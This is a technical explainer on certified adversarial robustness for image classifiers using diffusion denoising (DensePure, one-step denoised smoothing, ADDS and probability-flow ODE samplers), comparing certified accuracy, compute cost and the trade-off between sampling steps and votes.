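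The argument requires that the base classifier's output not depend on earlier inputs or outputs, a condition Voráček and Hein (2022) state in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*. Their counterexample is a classifier that returns one label for its first million calls and the other label after that. A certification run with 100,000 copies would get the same label every time, but the certificate would become false once the label changed. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) similarly assumes that the randomness is independent for each input. DensePure meets the condition if every run gets a fresh seed.

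The K runs on one noisy copy share the same smoothing noise, so their labels are not independent evidence about p_A. Entering all N × K labels into the confidence bound as separate trials would make the bound too tight. It would also bound the wrong classifier, the one that uses a single run per copy.

The certificate applies only to the exact system the defender tested. The diffusion model, the classifier, σ, the choice of timesteps, K and the rule for ties all affect h, so they have to stay the same in deployment. In the example with q = 0.9 and q = 0.6, a defender might certify a radius of 0.41 with forty votes and then deploy the system with one vote to save computation. The radius for the deployed system is only 0.17, so its prediction isn't guaranteed to withstand an attack of size 0.3. The seeds don't have to stay the same, because h already averages over them. A defender could fix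 one set of K seeds for all inputs, which would make the base classifier deterministic, but the certificate would then hold only for those seeds.

The defender can change N, the number of noisy copies, because it affects only how precisely they estimate the smoothed classifier's answer. For everyday predictions, Cohen and colleagues give a separate procedure that can work with far fewer copies. It returns the smoothed classifier's label or abstains, and the chance that it returns any other label is at most α. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, without a denoiser, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. The certificate protects against wrong labels but not against abstentions. A change slightly smaller than the certified radius may leave the top two labels almost level, so an attacker could make the procedure abstain most of the time.

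The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Voráček and Hein built a classifier that exploits the rounding, and standard smoothing certified a radius of 1.26 around a point that had an adversarial example at a distance of about 0.8. They give a corrected procedure that adds almost no computation for images. On the ordinary classifiers they tested, it produced nearly the same certificates as the standard procedure. The problem affects randomized smoothing in general, whether or not the base classifier is random.

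### Results with forty votes

Xiao and colleagues compared DensePure with their rerun of the one-step defence on 500 images each from ImageNet (N = 10,000) and CIFAR-10 (N = 100,000). Each cell in the tables below gives the certified accuracy, in per cent, of the one-step defence and then of DensePure. A dash means that N is too small to certify that radius at that σ, even if every copy receives the same label.

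| ImageNet | ε = 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 82.0 → 84.0 | 74.0 → 77.8 | – | – | – | – |
| σ = 0.5 | 77.2 → 80.2 | 71.8 → 75.6 | 59.8 → 67.0 | 47.0 → 54.6 | – | – |
| σ = 1.0 | 64.6 → 67.8 | 57.8 → 61.4 | 49.2 → 55.6 | 40.6 → 50.0 | 31.0 → 42.2 | 19.0 → 25.8 |

| CIFAR-10 | ε = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 88.0 → 87.6 | 73.8 → 76.6 | 56.2 → 64.6 | 41.6 → 50.4 | – |
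| σ = 0.5 | 74.2 → 73.6 | 62.0 → 65.4 | 50.4 → 55.6 | 40.2 → 46.0 | 31.0 → 37.4 |
| σ = 1.0 | 49.4 → 55.0 | 41.4 → 47.8 | 34.2 → 40.8 | 27.8 → 33.0 | 21.8 → 28.2 |

DensePure did better everywhere except at radius zero on CIFAR-10 with the two lower noise levels, where it lost 0.4 and 0.6 points. Those losses are two and three images out of 500, so they could easily be due to chance. The gains of 11.2 points on ImageNet at ε = 2.0 and 8.4 points on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.5 are 56 and 42 images, which are very unlikely to be due to chance.

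On ImageNet, the gains tend to be larger at larger radii, where almost all the noisy copies of an image must receive the same label. The one-step defence already labels many images correctly but with too little agreement to certify them at those radii, and a modest increase in agreement is enough.

The rerun may exaggerate the gain on CIFAR-10, where Carlini and colleagues' original one-step figures were higher than in the rerun. Against the original figures, DensePure has no advantage at ε = 0.25, leads by 1.6 points at 0.5, and leads by about five points at 0.75 and 1.0. On ImageNet the original figures were mostly lower than in the rerun, so using them would make DensePure's gains look larger.

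On ImageNet, DensePure also overtook the ensemble method of Yang and colleagues at large radii, leading by 2.4 points at ε = 3.0. On CIFAR-10, the best classifiers trained on noise stayed about two points ahead of DensePure at ε = 0.75 and 1.0. DensePure had an advantage in the ImageNet comparison because its BEiT classifier was trained on additional images.

Xiao and colleagues tested weaker classifiers separately at σ = 0.25. With a Wide-ResNet trained only on CIFAR-10, DensePure raised certified accuracy from 66% to 77% at ε = 0.25 and from 37% to 50% at ε = 0.75. With a Wide-ResNet on ImageNet, certified accuracy rose from 67% to 72% and from 48% to 61% at the same radii. The CIFAR-10 gains are larger than those with the stronger ViT classifier, possibly because a weaker classifier has more trouble with the blurred images from one-step denoising and so benefits more from sharp samples.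 The 77% is also higher than the best earlier method achieved without extra data, whereas the one-step defence with a classifier of this kind had fallen short of that method.

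## Counting the cost of one certificate

DensePure costs far more than one-step denoising because N, K and b multiply. Each of the K runs on a noisy copy takes b network evaluations and one classifier pass, so a certificate based on N copies needs

N × K × b network evaluations, plus N × K classifier passes

With Xiao and colleagues' ImageNet settings (N = 10,000, K = 40, b = 10), DensePure needs 4 million network evaluations and 400,000 classifier passes to certify one image. The one-step defence needs 10,000 of each. On CIFAR-10, where N is 100,000, DensePure needs 40 million network evaluations and the one-step defence needs 100,000, although the diffusion model is much smaller than the one for ImageNet.

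The formula leaves out the small batch of copies that the procedure uses to guess the most likely class. A hundred extra copies add only 1% when N = 10,000, but at 400 evaluations per copy they require 40,000 evaluations, four times as many as an entire one-step certificate requires.

One certification run covers every radius, because it produces a number, R, that the defender can compare with any ε. Each σ needs its own run because changing σ changes the noisy copies. Xiao and colleagues' main comparison uses 500 images per benchmark and three noise levels, so the formula gives 6 billion evaluations on ImageNet and 60 billion on CIFAR-10. These totals exclude their experiments with other settings.

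All K runs on a noisy copy start from the same image at the same timestep, so the network's first output is the same in each. The runs diverge only when the sampler then adds fresh noise. An implementation could compute the first output once and reuse it, which would reduce the evaluations per copy from K × b to 1 + K(b − 1). This would save about 10% for K = 40 and b = 10 (361 evaluations instead of 400) and 45% for K = 10 and b = 2 (11 instead of 20). The labels would have the same distribution, so certified accuracy wouldn't fall. Xiao and colleagues describe K complete runs, and the estimates below use K × b.

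### From evaluations to hours

Zhang and colleagues timed the one-step defence on a single RTX A6000, a workstation graphics card. Denoising 10,000 copies of one ImageNet picture took 553 seconds, or about 55 milliseconds per copy. Classifying them with a ResNet-50 took another 11 seconds. On CIFAR-10, denoising 100,000 copies took 90 seconds, or less than a millisecond per copy.

The diffusion model thus accounts for about 98% of the time on ImageNet. When Zhang and colleagues classified every denoised copy 21 times instead of once, the total rose only from 564 to 776 seconds. They call the reverse step the main bottleneck and therefore consider DensePure's repeated runs impractical.

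They didn't time DensePure itself, but we can estimate its running time from theirs. The network does the same amount of work at every timestep, so 400 evaluations per copy should take about 400 times as long as one:

- **K = 40, b = 10:** 553 × 400 seconds, or about 61 hours for one ImageNet image. Forty rounds of ResNet-50 classification would add only seven minutes.
- **K = 10, b = 2:** 553 × 20 seconds, or about 3 hours. Xiao and colleagues, who list high time complexity as a limitation of their method, offer this as a cheaper setting.

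Certifying 500 ImageNet images at 61 hours each would take one card about 3.5 years for a single noise level, and more than ten years for all three. The one-step defence would take a little over three days per noise level for the same images.

DensePure would take about 10 hours to certify one CIFAR-10 image on a single A6000 with K = 40 and b = 10. Certifying all 10,000 test images, as Carlini and colleagues did with one-step denoising, would take more than eleven years for each noise level, which is probably why Xiao and colleagues used only 500.

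### Timings on other hardware

Carlini and colleagues timed the one-step defence on an A100, a data-centre GPU. On CIFAR-10, the diffusion model and the ViT classifier together processed 825 images per second, so 100,000 copies take 121 seconds. This agrees fairly well with Zhang and colleagues' total of 97 seconds, which they measured with a smaller classifier.

The ImageNet figure is harder to interpret. Carlini and colleagues report a latency of "1.5 seconds per image" at a batch size of 32. If each noisy copy took 1.5 seconds, 10,000 copies would take 15,000 seconds, or more than four hours. That is about 27 times the 564 seconds that Zhang and colleagues needed with the same diffusion model on an A6000, which is usually slower than an A100. If a batch of 32 took 1.5 seconds, the 10,000 copies would need 313 batches and about 470 seconds, which is close to Zhang and colleagues' time.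 The second reading must be right. It also makes Carlini and colleagues' evaluation more plausible, because 1,000 images at three noise levels would take about 16 days of GPU time rather than 17 months.

Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) report more recent timings in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*. They measured how long each of several defences took to certify one image on a single A800, a version of the A100 made for the Chinese market. The table shows their results beside the earlier ones.

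| Benchmark | Defence | GPU | N | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | One step, with ResNet-50 | A6000 | 10,000 | 9 min 24 s |
| ImageNet | One step, with BEiT | A100 | 10,000 | about 7 min 50 s (calculated) |
| ImageNet | One step, with a smaller ViT | A800 | 10,000 | 3 min 52 s |
| ImageNet | DensePure, K = 1 | A800 | 10,000 | 17 min 8 s |
| ImageNet | DensePure, K = 5 | A800 | 10,000 | 52 min 20 s |
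| ImageNet | Classifier trained on noise, no denoiser | A800 | 100,000 | 1 min 20 s |
| CIFAR-10 | One step, with ResNet-110 | A6000 | 100,000 | 1 min 37 s |
| CIFAR-10 | One step, with ViT | A100 | 100,000 | about 2 min (calculated) |
| CIFAR-10 | One step | A800 | 100,000 | 52 s |

Even one-step denoising is slow compared with ordinary randomized smoothing. On the A800, processing one noisy copy of an ImageNet image took about 23 milliseconds with the diffusion model and a classifier, but less than one millisecond with a classifier trained on noise. Lei and colleagues' own method trains one network to label noisy images directly, without a separate denoiser, and it certified an image from 10,000 copies in 6 seconds.

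The DensePure timings from Lei and colleagues provide a test of the formula. Their single-vote version used b = 5 and took 4.4 times as long as one step. The ratio should be slightly below five, because the extra steps don't require extra classification. The two timings imply about 199 seconds for each round of 10,000 network evaluations and 33 seconds for each round of classification.

The result for five votes doesn't fit as well. Five runs per copy should take five times as long as one, or about 86 minutes, but the measured time was 52. Sharing the first evaluation among the five runs would reduce the prediction only to about 72 minutes. The GPU may have been used more fully with more runs to process at once. Or the five-vote version may have used fewer steps, since Lei and colleagues mention b = 5 when discussing the result without voting. With b = 3, the formula predicts 52.5 minutes,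 almost exactly the measured time, but b = 3 is a guess.

Scaling the A800 figures up to K = 40 and b = 10 gives about 22 hours per ImageNet image, compared with 61 on the A6000. With K = 10 and b = 2, the A800 would take about 70 minutes. DensePure is therefore roughly three times as fast on the A800, but the one-step defence speeds up too, so the ratio between their running times hardly changes.

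Classification can take longer than it did with the ResNet-50. Zhang and colleagues used images of 224 by 224 pixels, but they note that the BEiT classifier in Carlini and colleagues' defence works on images of 512 by 512. If the diffusion model is as fast on an A100 as on an A800, BEiT must account for around 270 of the 470 seconds, more than the denoising. Forty votes with that classifier would add about three hours to the 22 hours of diffusion.

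When Lei and colleagues reran DensePure in 2025, they used no more than five votes, compared with the 40 behind its published results. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, which also reran DensePure that year, had the same five-vote limit. It tested 250 ImageNet images and kept only 20 of the diffusion model's 1,000 timesteps.

### The steps DensePure already skips

Certification would take much more compute without the shortened reverse process. Hedayatnia and colleagues point out that the compute needed for iterative denoising grows in proportion to the starting timestep, which depends on σ. The table shows how much compute one ImageNet image would need on the A6000 with forty complete runs per copy on the linear 1,000-step schedule.

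| σ | Steps in a complete run | Saving from b = 10 | Estimated time with K = 40 and no skipped steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | about 145 | 14 times | 37 days |
| 0.5 | about 259 | 26 times | 66 days |
| 1.0 | about 397 | 40 times | 102 days |

With b fixed at 10, every noise level takes the same number of evaluations, so the saving is largest under heavy noise. At σ = 1.0, each of the ten steps covers about 40 of the original ones, and a complete run needs almost as many evaluations as forty runs of ten steps. A defender with 400 evaluations per copy could choose either one sample from a complete run or a vote among forty rougher ones.

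The number of steps depends on the noise schedule. On Nichol and Dhariwal's cosine schedule with 4,000 steps, reverse diffusion from the same noise levels starts at about steps 1,160, 1,980 and 2,810. Carlini and colleagues can therefore say that one-step denoising replaces several hundred or even several thousand passes. Taking ten evenly spaced steps on that schedule would reduce the number of passes by a factor of 116 to 281.

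### What can run in parallel

The wait for a certificate can be shorter than the total GPU time. The noisy copies don't depend on one another, and neither do the K runs on each copy, so a defender can spread all N × K runs over the available GPUs. The steps within a run still have to happen in order, because each step needs the image from the previous one.

For ImageNet with K = 40 and N = 10,000, one certificate requires 400,000 independent runs of ten steps each. If 400 A6000 cards shared the runs evenly, they would finish in about nine minutes, the time one card takes to compute the one-step certificate, but they would still use 61 hours of GPU time in total.

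Adding GPUs would shorten the wait until each had only one batch of runs to process. Carlini and colleagues' A100 took 1.5 seconds to denoise and classify a batch of 32, so ten steps and one classification would take at most 15 seconds. A complete run from σ = 1.0 could take up to ten minutes on the same GPU, and more GPUs wouldn't shorten that much. Halving K or b saves about the same GPU time, but only a smaller b reduces this minimum wait.

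On a single GPU, parallel processing helps only until the GPU is fully occupied. The 10,000 noisy copies are already enough to fill large batches without voting, so forty votes take close to forty times as long.

Li and colleagues note that a deterministic reverse process doesn't need a vote. K is then 1, so each copy requires only the evaluations in one run.

### Labelling an image in everyday use

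All the times so far are for certification, which researchers run once on each test image to measure certified accuracy. Someone who only wants a label can use Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure, which takes less compute but doesn't calculate a radius. A user who wants a proven radius for a new picture has to run the whole certification procedure on it.

A prediction with n copies takes n × K × b network evaluations. The defender can choose n freely but must keep K and b as they were during certification. The following estimates give the denoising time for one ImageNet picture on the A6000.

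| Noisy copies | One step | K = 10, b = 2 | K = 40, b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 seconds | 11 seconds | 4 minutes |
| 100 | 6 seconds | 2 minutes | 37 minutes |
| 1,000 | 55 seconds | 18 minutes | 6 hours |

Carlini and colleagues mention 10 copies as an example of a small number for prediction. That is enough for a simple majority vote, but not for a prediction with the usual failure probability of α = 0.001. The prediction procedure tests whether the most common label's lead over the second could be due to chance. If the two labels were equally likely, all ten copies would agree with probability 2/2¹⁰, or about 0.002. This is above α, so the procedure would abstain on every image. Eleven unanimous copies are just enough. With 100 copies split between two labels, at least 67 have to agree.

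If voting makes DensePure's labels more consistent, the leading label needs fewer copies to pass the test. But this saving is far too small to offset the 400 evaluations each copy requires. Even in the best case, with eleven unanimous copies, DensePure would need 4,400 evaluations and about four minutes on the A6000. In that time, the one-step defence could classify more than 4,000 noisy copies.

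## What happens to certified accuracy with fewer steps and fewer votes

DensePure uses 400 network evaluations per noisy copy, ten steps for each of forty votes, so a defender can save computation by reducing either the steps or the votes. With fewer votes, the diffusion model's randomness affects the final label more. Reducing the steps makes each run less random, but its output is blurrier.

### Running only some of the timesteps

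DensePure shortens the reverse process with a method from Nichol and Dhariwal that runs only an evenly spaced selection of the timesteps. The network needs no retraining, because it has already learned to denoise at every timestep. The sampler only has to recalculate the noise constants for the longer jumps. For a jump from timestep t down to timestep s, the constant is

β = 1 − ᾱ_t / ᾱ_s

When s = t − 1, this is the ordinary β_t. The fresh noise that the sampler adds after the jump has a variance somewhere between β and a smaller value:

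β̃ = β · (1 − ᾱ_s) / (1 − ᾱ_t)

The larger variance would be right if clean images were Gaussian noise, and the smaller one if there were only one clean image. Nichol and Dhariwal's network has an extra output that sets the variance between these two values, so the fresh noise adjusts to the length of the jump. Models with a fixed variance lost much more image quality when they skipped steps. With the learned variance, 100 steps were enough to reach nearly the best FID, a standard measure of how closely generated pictures resemble real ones.

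Xiao and colleagues apply this to the n timesteps that remain when a run starts from a noisy copy. They keep b of them, starting at n, going down by about n/b at a time and finishing at 1. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, n is about 145, which gives:

- **b = 2:** 145, 1
- **b = 10:** 145, 130, 116, 101, 87, 72, 58, 43, 29, 1

In the ten-step run, the first jump takes ᾱ from 0.800 to 0.835. This makes β about 0.042 and β̃ about 0.034, so the fresh noise has a standard deviation of 0.19 to 0.20 in the diffusion model's units, whatever the network outputs. The two-step run jumps straight to ᾱ = 0.9999, which makes β 0.20 and β̃ 0.0001, so the standard deviation can be anything from 0.01 to 0.45. The randomness of a two-step run therefore depends almost entirely on an output that the network learned for jumps of a single timestep. The indexing in Xiao and colleagues' formula is also ambiguous, and on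 another reading the two steps would be 145 and 72, which would narrow the range to 0.21 to 0.39.

The same b gives a coarser schedule under heavier noise because the run covers more timesteps. The table shows how many steps at the same average spacing a sampler would take to generate a picture from pure noise.

| Benchmark | σ | n | Equivalent for b = 2 | Equivalent for b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
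| ImageNet | 0.25 | 145 | 14 | 69 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 259 | 8 | 39 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 397 | 5 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 1,160 | 7 | 34 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 1,980 | 4 | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 2,810 | 3 | 14 |

All of these step counts are below the 100 that Nichol and Dhariwal needed for near-optimal image quality. A classifier may still recognise an image with visible flaws, so poor image quality doesn't necessarily mean poor certified accuracy.

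Reverse diffusion adds fresh noise only between steps, so a run of b steps contains b − 1 random draws. One-step denoising has none, so voting can change the result only when b ≥ 2.

### Sharper images, more random labels

In the earlier one-dimensional example, one-step denoising turned a noisy value of 0.2 into about 0.2, while an exact run ended on +1 about 60% of the time and on −1 otherwise. Suppose a two-step run halves the noise level from 1 to 0.5 and then takes the posterior mean. Its results lie 0.7 to 0.8 away from zero on average, much closer to a real image than the one-step result. But only 61% to 68% of runs end on the positive side, depending on how much fresh noise the sampler adds.

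Extra steps thus help the classifier by removing blur, but they also hurt it by making the label less predictable. For example, the classifier might recognise the dog in a photograph in 75% of the one-step images. With ten steps, 80% of the noisy copies might each produce a recognisable dog in eight runs out of ten, and the other 20% in three runs out of ten.

| Method | Noisy copies labelled "dog" | Radius at σ = 0.25 |
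|---|---|---|
| Ten steps, one vote | 70% | 0.13 |
| One step | 75% | 0.17 |
| Ten steps, forty votes | 80% | 0.21 |

A single random ten-step run does worse than the blurred one-step image, even though ten-step images are easier to recognise. Voting across runs removes most of the randomness and keeps the benefit of the sharper images. If the classifier had recognised the dog in 85% of the one-step images, neither ten-step version would have been worth running.

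### What the experiments found about b

Xiao and colleagues likewise found that more steps raised certified accuracy with a majority vote and lowered it without one. They compared runs of 1, 2 and 10 steps at σ = 0.5 and 1.0.

Xiao and colleagues present these results as graphs and print exact figures only for the two extremes, one-step denoising and the full forty votes with ten steps. The gap between them is the certified accuracy lost by cutting both steps and votes to the minimum, and on ImageNet it tends to widen with the radius. They also made a smaller comparison at σ = 0.25 with the BEiT classifier, apparently on about 100 images, since every figure is a whole percentage. In that comparison the gap was 2 percentage points at ε = 0.25, 5 at 0.5 and 11 at 0.75.

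The radius seems to matter more than the noise level. At ε = 0.5 on ImageNet, the gap is 3.8, 3.8 and 3.6 points at the three values of σ. On CIFAR-10 at the same radius, it is 8.4, 5.2 and 6.6 points, with no steady trend. The coarser schedule at σ = 1.0 evidently didn't eliminate DensePure's advantage, but it may have reduced it. A test with b in proportion to n would show whether it did.

*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) gives exact figures for DensePure with very few votes, from a rerun on 250 ImageNet images with the BEiT classifier and higher noise levels than Xiao and colleagues used. The table gives certified accuracy at radius zero, in per cent.

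| Method | σ = 1.0 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 62.0 | 38.4 | 26.8 |
| DensePure, one vote | 57.6 | 40.0 | 25.6 |
| DensePure, five votes | 61.6 | 45.6 | 31.2 |

At σ = 1.0, a single DensePure run per copy did 4.4 points worse than one-step denoising, which agrees with Xiao and colleagues' result for runs without a vote. At σ = 1.5 and 2.0, the two methods differed by only four and three images respectively, and each method was ahead once. One-step images are very blurred at these noise levels, so the benefit of DensePure's sharper images may roughly balance the extra randomness of its sampling.

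Using five votes instead of one raised DensePure's certified accuracy by 4.0 to 5.6 points. At σ = 1.0, it still only matched one-step denoising, whereas Xiao and colleagues used forty votes and found DensePure 3.2 points ahead at the same noise level and radius. Five votes were probably too few to produce that lead, although the test images and the spacing of the steps also differed.

Voting sometimes lowered the share of images whose most frequent label was correct, a measure that, unlike certified accuracy, includes images the defence could not certify. For DensePure, going from one vote to five lowered this share from 58.0% to 55.2% at σ = 1.5 and from 46.4% to 45.2% at σ = 2.0, but didn't change it at σ = 1.0. The paper attributes this to hard images, where several labels are common and voting can make a wrong one the most frequent. In the examples the paper shows, this happened only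 on images that the defence could not certify anyway.

### How many votes are enough

Xiao and colleagues varied the number of votes, K, with b fixed at 10. Certified accuracy increased with K at all three noise levels and had almost stopped rising at K = 40, so they chose that value.

The pattern follows from how majority votes work. As before, q is the share of runs on one noisy copy that give the right label. The table shows the chance that the majority is right, assuming two possible labels and a coin toss to settle ties.

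| q | 1 vote | 5 votes | 10 votes | 40 votes | 100 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.95 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.99 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |

Five or ten votes are enough for copies with a clear majority. More votes help only copies that are close to a tie, and most images probably have few of those.

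Those few copies can still determine whether an image passes at a large radius. Suppose 99% of an image's noisy copies always get the right label and the other 1% have q = 0.6. If p_A were known exactly, the radius at σ = 0.25 would be 0.66 with one vote, 0.70 with ten and 0.77 with forty, so only forty votes would be enough to certify the image at ε = 0.75. A defender who cares mainly about small radii can therefore cut K further than one who needs large ones.

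An even number of votes is slightly wasteful. With two labels and ties broken by a fair coin, 40 votes are exactly as accurate as 39, 10 as accurate as 9, and two as accurate as one. The last vote can affect the result only by turning a one-vote lead into a tie, which helps accuracy as often as it hurts it. With more than two labels, the equality is not exact.

A defender could also stop once 21 of the 40 runs have produced the same label, because the remaining runs can't change the majority. Every noisy copy would get the same label as it would after all 40, so the certificate would be unaffected. This would save almost half the runs on copies where all the labels agree. On a GPU, the saving would require replacing finished copies with new ones to keep the batches full.

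### Dividing a fixed number of evaluations

A defender with limited compute has to choose between more steps and more votes. Xiao and colleagues' experiments don't show which is better, because they changed one number at a time and let the total computation rise. Forty votes with ten steps each beat forty votes with two steps each, but took five times as many evaluations. The fair comparison would be with 200 votes of two steps each, which they didn't report.

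They say that their reduced setting of K = 10 and b = 2, which takes 20 evaluations per copy, can reach "nontrivial certified accuracy". On ImageNet, they tested it with two older classifiers, a Wide-ResNet-50-2 and a ResNet-152, and it outperformed one-step denoising at all three noise levels. The graphs don't include the full method for comparison, so they don't show how much of its gain the reduced setting keeps.

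The number of votes a budget allows also depends on whether the runs on a copy share their first network evaluation, which is the same in all of them. The table shows the largest possible K for two budgets.

| b | 20 evaluations, separate runs | 20 evaluations, first one shared | 400 evaluations, separate runs | 400 evaluations, first one shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 19 | 200 | 399 |
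| 5 | 4 | 4 | 80 | 99 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 40 | 44 |

With 20 evaluations, ten-step runs allow only two votes, which do little or nothing to reduce the randomness. Two-step runs are the obvious choice, especially if they share the first evaluation and get 19 votes. With 400 evaluations, adding steps is probably better than adding votes, because certified accuracy hardly improves after about forty votes. If the steps are so coarse that a run tends towards the wrong label, more votes can't correct it. The best b should therefore rise with the number of evaluations, but experiments are needed to find where the change occurs.

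The choice between more votes and more steps also depends on the classifier's speed. On the earlier estimate for an A100, the BEiT classifier takes about a third longer per image than the diffusion network. If the votes share the first evaluation, 19 votes of two steps would take about twice as long as four votes of five steps. A ResNet-50 is much faster than the diffusion network, so it adds negligible time.

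Xiao and colleagues also didn't test voting with more than ten steps, or with steps concentrated at the most important noise levels. A few steps at the noise levels where a blurred shape becomes a particular animal might help the classifier choose the right label more than the same number spread evenly. The final steps mostly determine fine detail, which the classifier may not need.

### Using the input at more than one step

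The defences described so far use the original picture once, to make a copy with added noise of standard deviation σ, and everything afterwards depends only on that copy. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* proposes ADDS, which uses the original picture repeatedly during the reverse process and adds noise each time.

To certify such a system, a defender needs to know how much protection several noisy uses provide together. If they add noise with standard deviations σ₁, σ₂ and so on, they reveal as much about the picture as a single use with noise σ, where

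1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + …

Four uses with noise 2 are therefore equivalent to one use with noise 1. This rule comes from Gaussian differential privacy, a theory of how much a random output reveals about its input. Robustness depends on how well someone could tell from the output whether the input was the original picture or an attacker's altered version. The usual formula, with the combined σ, then gives the certified radius.

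ADDS processes each sample as follows:

1. Start from pure noise at the highest timestep.
2. Run the diffusion network to get its estimate x̂_0 of the clean image.
3. Move the estimate towards the real picture x by replacing it with (1 − s) · x̂_0 + s · x. The guidance strength s was 0.8 at σ = 1.0 and 1.5, and 0.9 at σ = 2.0.
4. Complete the reverse step as usual by blending the result with the current noisy image and adding fresh noise.
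5. Subtract the cost of this use of x from a total budget of 1/σ². When the budget is gone, finish the reverse process without x.

The fresh noise in step 4 hides the picture, so the sampler doesn't have to add any other noise to it. The cost of a step is

s² · ᾱ_{t−1} · β_t² / ((1 − ᾱ_t)² · v_t)

where v_t is the variance of the fresh noise and t − 1 stands for the next timestep in the shortened schedule. The network chooses v_t separately for each pixel value and can base it on the results of earlier steps, so nobody knows the costs in advance. A privacy filter keeps a running total for every pixel value and blocks any use of x that would exceed the budget. The published pseudocode starts that budget at 1/σ, but the proof requires 1/σ², and the two agree only when σ = 1.

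If the sampler in ADDS adds fresh noise with the smaller variance β̃, its steps use up a total of s² divided by the variance of the noise still in the image, measured relative to a full-strength picture. The budget therefore runs out when the remaining noise has a standard deviation of sσ. With s = 1, the image at that point is an ordinary noisy copy with noise σ, and finishing the reverse process from there amounts to DensePure with one vote. With s = 0.8, the image has 20% less noise, but part of its content comes from the network's predictions. The ADDS paper illustrates this trade-off with a blurry dog that might become a detailed cat.

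The experiments used the same images as the DensePure rerun, with N = 10,000 and 20 timesteps. After the budget runs out, one version of ADDS continues through all the remaining steps, while another takes the network's one-step estimate. The table gives certified accuracy at radius zero, in per cent.

| Method | σ = 1.0 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADDS, all steps, one vote | 58.8 | 40.8 | 27.6 |
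| ADDS, all steps, five votes | 60.4 | 46.8 | 32.0 |
| ADDS, one-step finish | 61.2 | 44.8 | 31.2 |

With five votes, ADDS and DensePure differ by at most three images, too few to show which is better. The one-step finish, without any voting, came within two images of DensePure with five votes at every noise level. Compared with ordinary one-step denoising, it was 6.4 points better at σ = 1.5 and 4.4 better at σ = 2.0, but 0.8 points worse at σ = 1.0. The paper suggests that one-step images at σ = 1.0 are already clear enough in most cases.

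The five-vote versions of both methods certified more images than the one-step finish at larger radii, although their lead narrowed as σ increased. The guided steps still add some randomness, because s is below 1 and part of each image comes from the network's estimates.

The paper shows its running times, measured on one A100, only as a graph, but the number of evaluations can be estimated from the schedule. By the calculation above, the budget lasts for 10 to 13 of the 20 steps, so finishing in one step takes about 11 to 14 evaluations per sample, compared with 20 for a complete run. With five votes, ADDS runs the guided part once and repeats only the rest, for a total of about 50 to 60 evaluations. DensePure with five votes needs roughly 35 to 50 if it uses the same spacing, because it starts partway through the schedule.

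At σ = 1.5 and 2.0, the one-step finish therefore matches the certified accuracy of five-vote DensePure at radius zero with at most about a third as many evaluations. The paper doesn't test σ = 0.25 or 0.5, the noise levels that give the best certified accuracy at small radii. One-step images are clearer at those levels than at σ = 1.0, where ADDS already had no advantage over a single evaluation.

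## Deterministic samplers and one-step consistency models

DensePure votes over several runs on each noisy copy because its reverse process adds fresh random noise between steps. A sampler that adds no noise always produces the same clean image from the same noisy copy, so one run per copy is enough. A network can also learn to reproduce such a sampler's final output in a single evaluation.

### The probability-flow ODE

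Yang Song and colleagues defined a deterministic version of the reverse process in 2021. It is an ordinary differential equation (ODE), which gives the direction and speed of movement at every moment. The equation is simplest if the image stays at full strength and t is the standard deviation of its noise, not a step number:

dx/dt = −t ∇ log p_t(x)

Here p_t is the density of images with that much noise. The sampler starts at the smoothing noise and follows the equation as t falls to zero. By Tweedie's formula, the gradient equals (m − x)/t², where m is the posterior mean, so the equation becomes

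dx/dt = (x − m) / t

When t falls by 1%, the image moves about 1% of the remaining distance to the posterior mean m. This mean changes as the image gets cleaner, so the sampler must evaluate the network again at each step. A single step all the way to t = 0 would land exactly on the m computed at the start, which makes one-step denoising the crudest way to solve this ODE.

Li and colleagues note that the ODE and the random process have the same distribution of images at every noise level. An exact ODE solver applied to many noisy images therefore produces realistic images in the right proportions.

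### An example with two clean images

Li and colleagues' example, in which the only clean "images" are +1 and −1 and both are equally common, can be worked out exactly. For a noisy value x with noise t, the posterior mean is

m = tanh(x/t²)

The paper's simplified version of this formula has a minus sign in the denominator where there should be a plus. With the minus sign, the mean would be 1 for almost every x.

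When x = 0.5 and t = 1, the mean is 0.46, and a random run returns +1 about 73% of the time. The ODE always reaches +1, because a path that starts above zero never crosses zero, and it needs few steps. With equal steps in t, one evaluation gives 0.46, two give 0.96 and three give 1.00 after rounding.

Whether this helps certification depends on the classifier. Suppose the original image is +1 and σ = 1. The table compares a classifier that uses only the sign with one that recognises no input between −0.5 and 0.5. Each cell gives the share of noisy copies labelled +1, followed by the certified radius if the defender knew that share exactly.

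| Method | Classifier that reads the sign | Classifier that fails between −0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One-step denoising | 84%, 1.00 | 67%, 0.45 |
| One random run | 78%, 0.76 | 78%, 0.76 |
| Very many votes | 84%, 1.00 | 84%, 1.00 |
| Probability-flow ODE | 84%, 1.00 | 84%, 1.00 |

The two clean images are 2 apart, so no classifier can certify a radius above 1 for both. With the sign-reading classifier, one-step denoising already reaches this limit, so neither the ODE nor voting can improve on it. With the other classifier, the ODE more than doubles the radius. The ODE's gain, like that from voting, therefore depends on how the classifier handles images between the clean ones, which for photographs are blurred.

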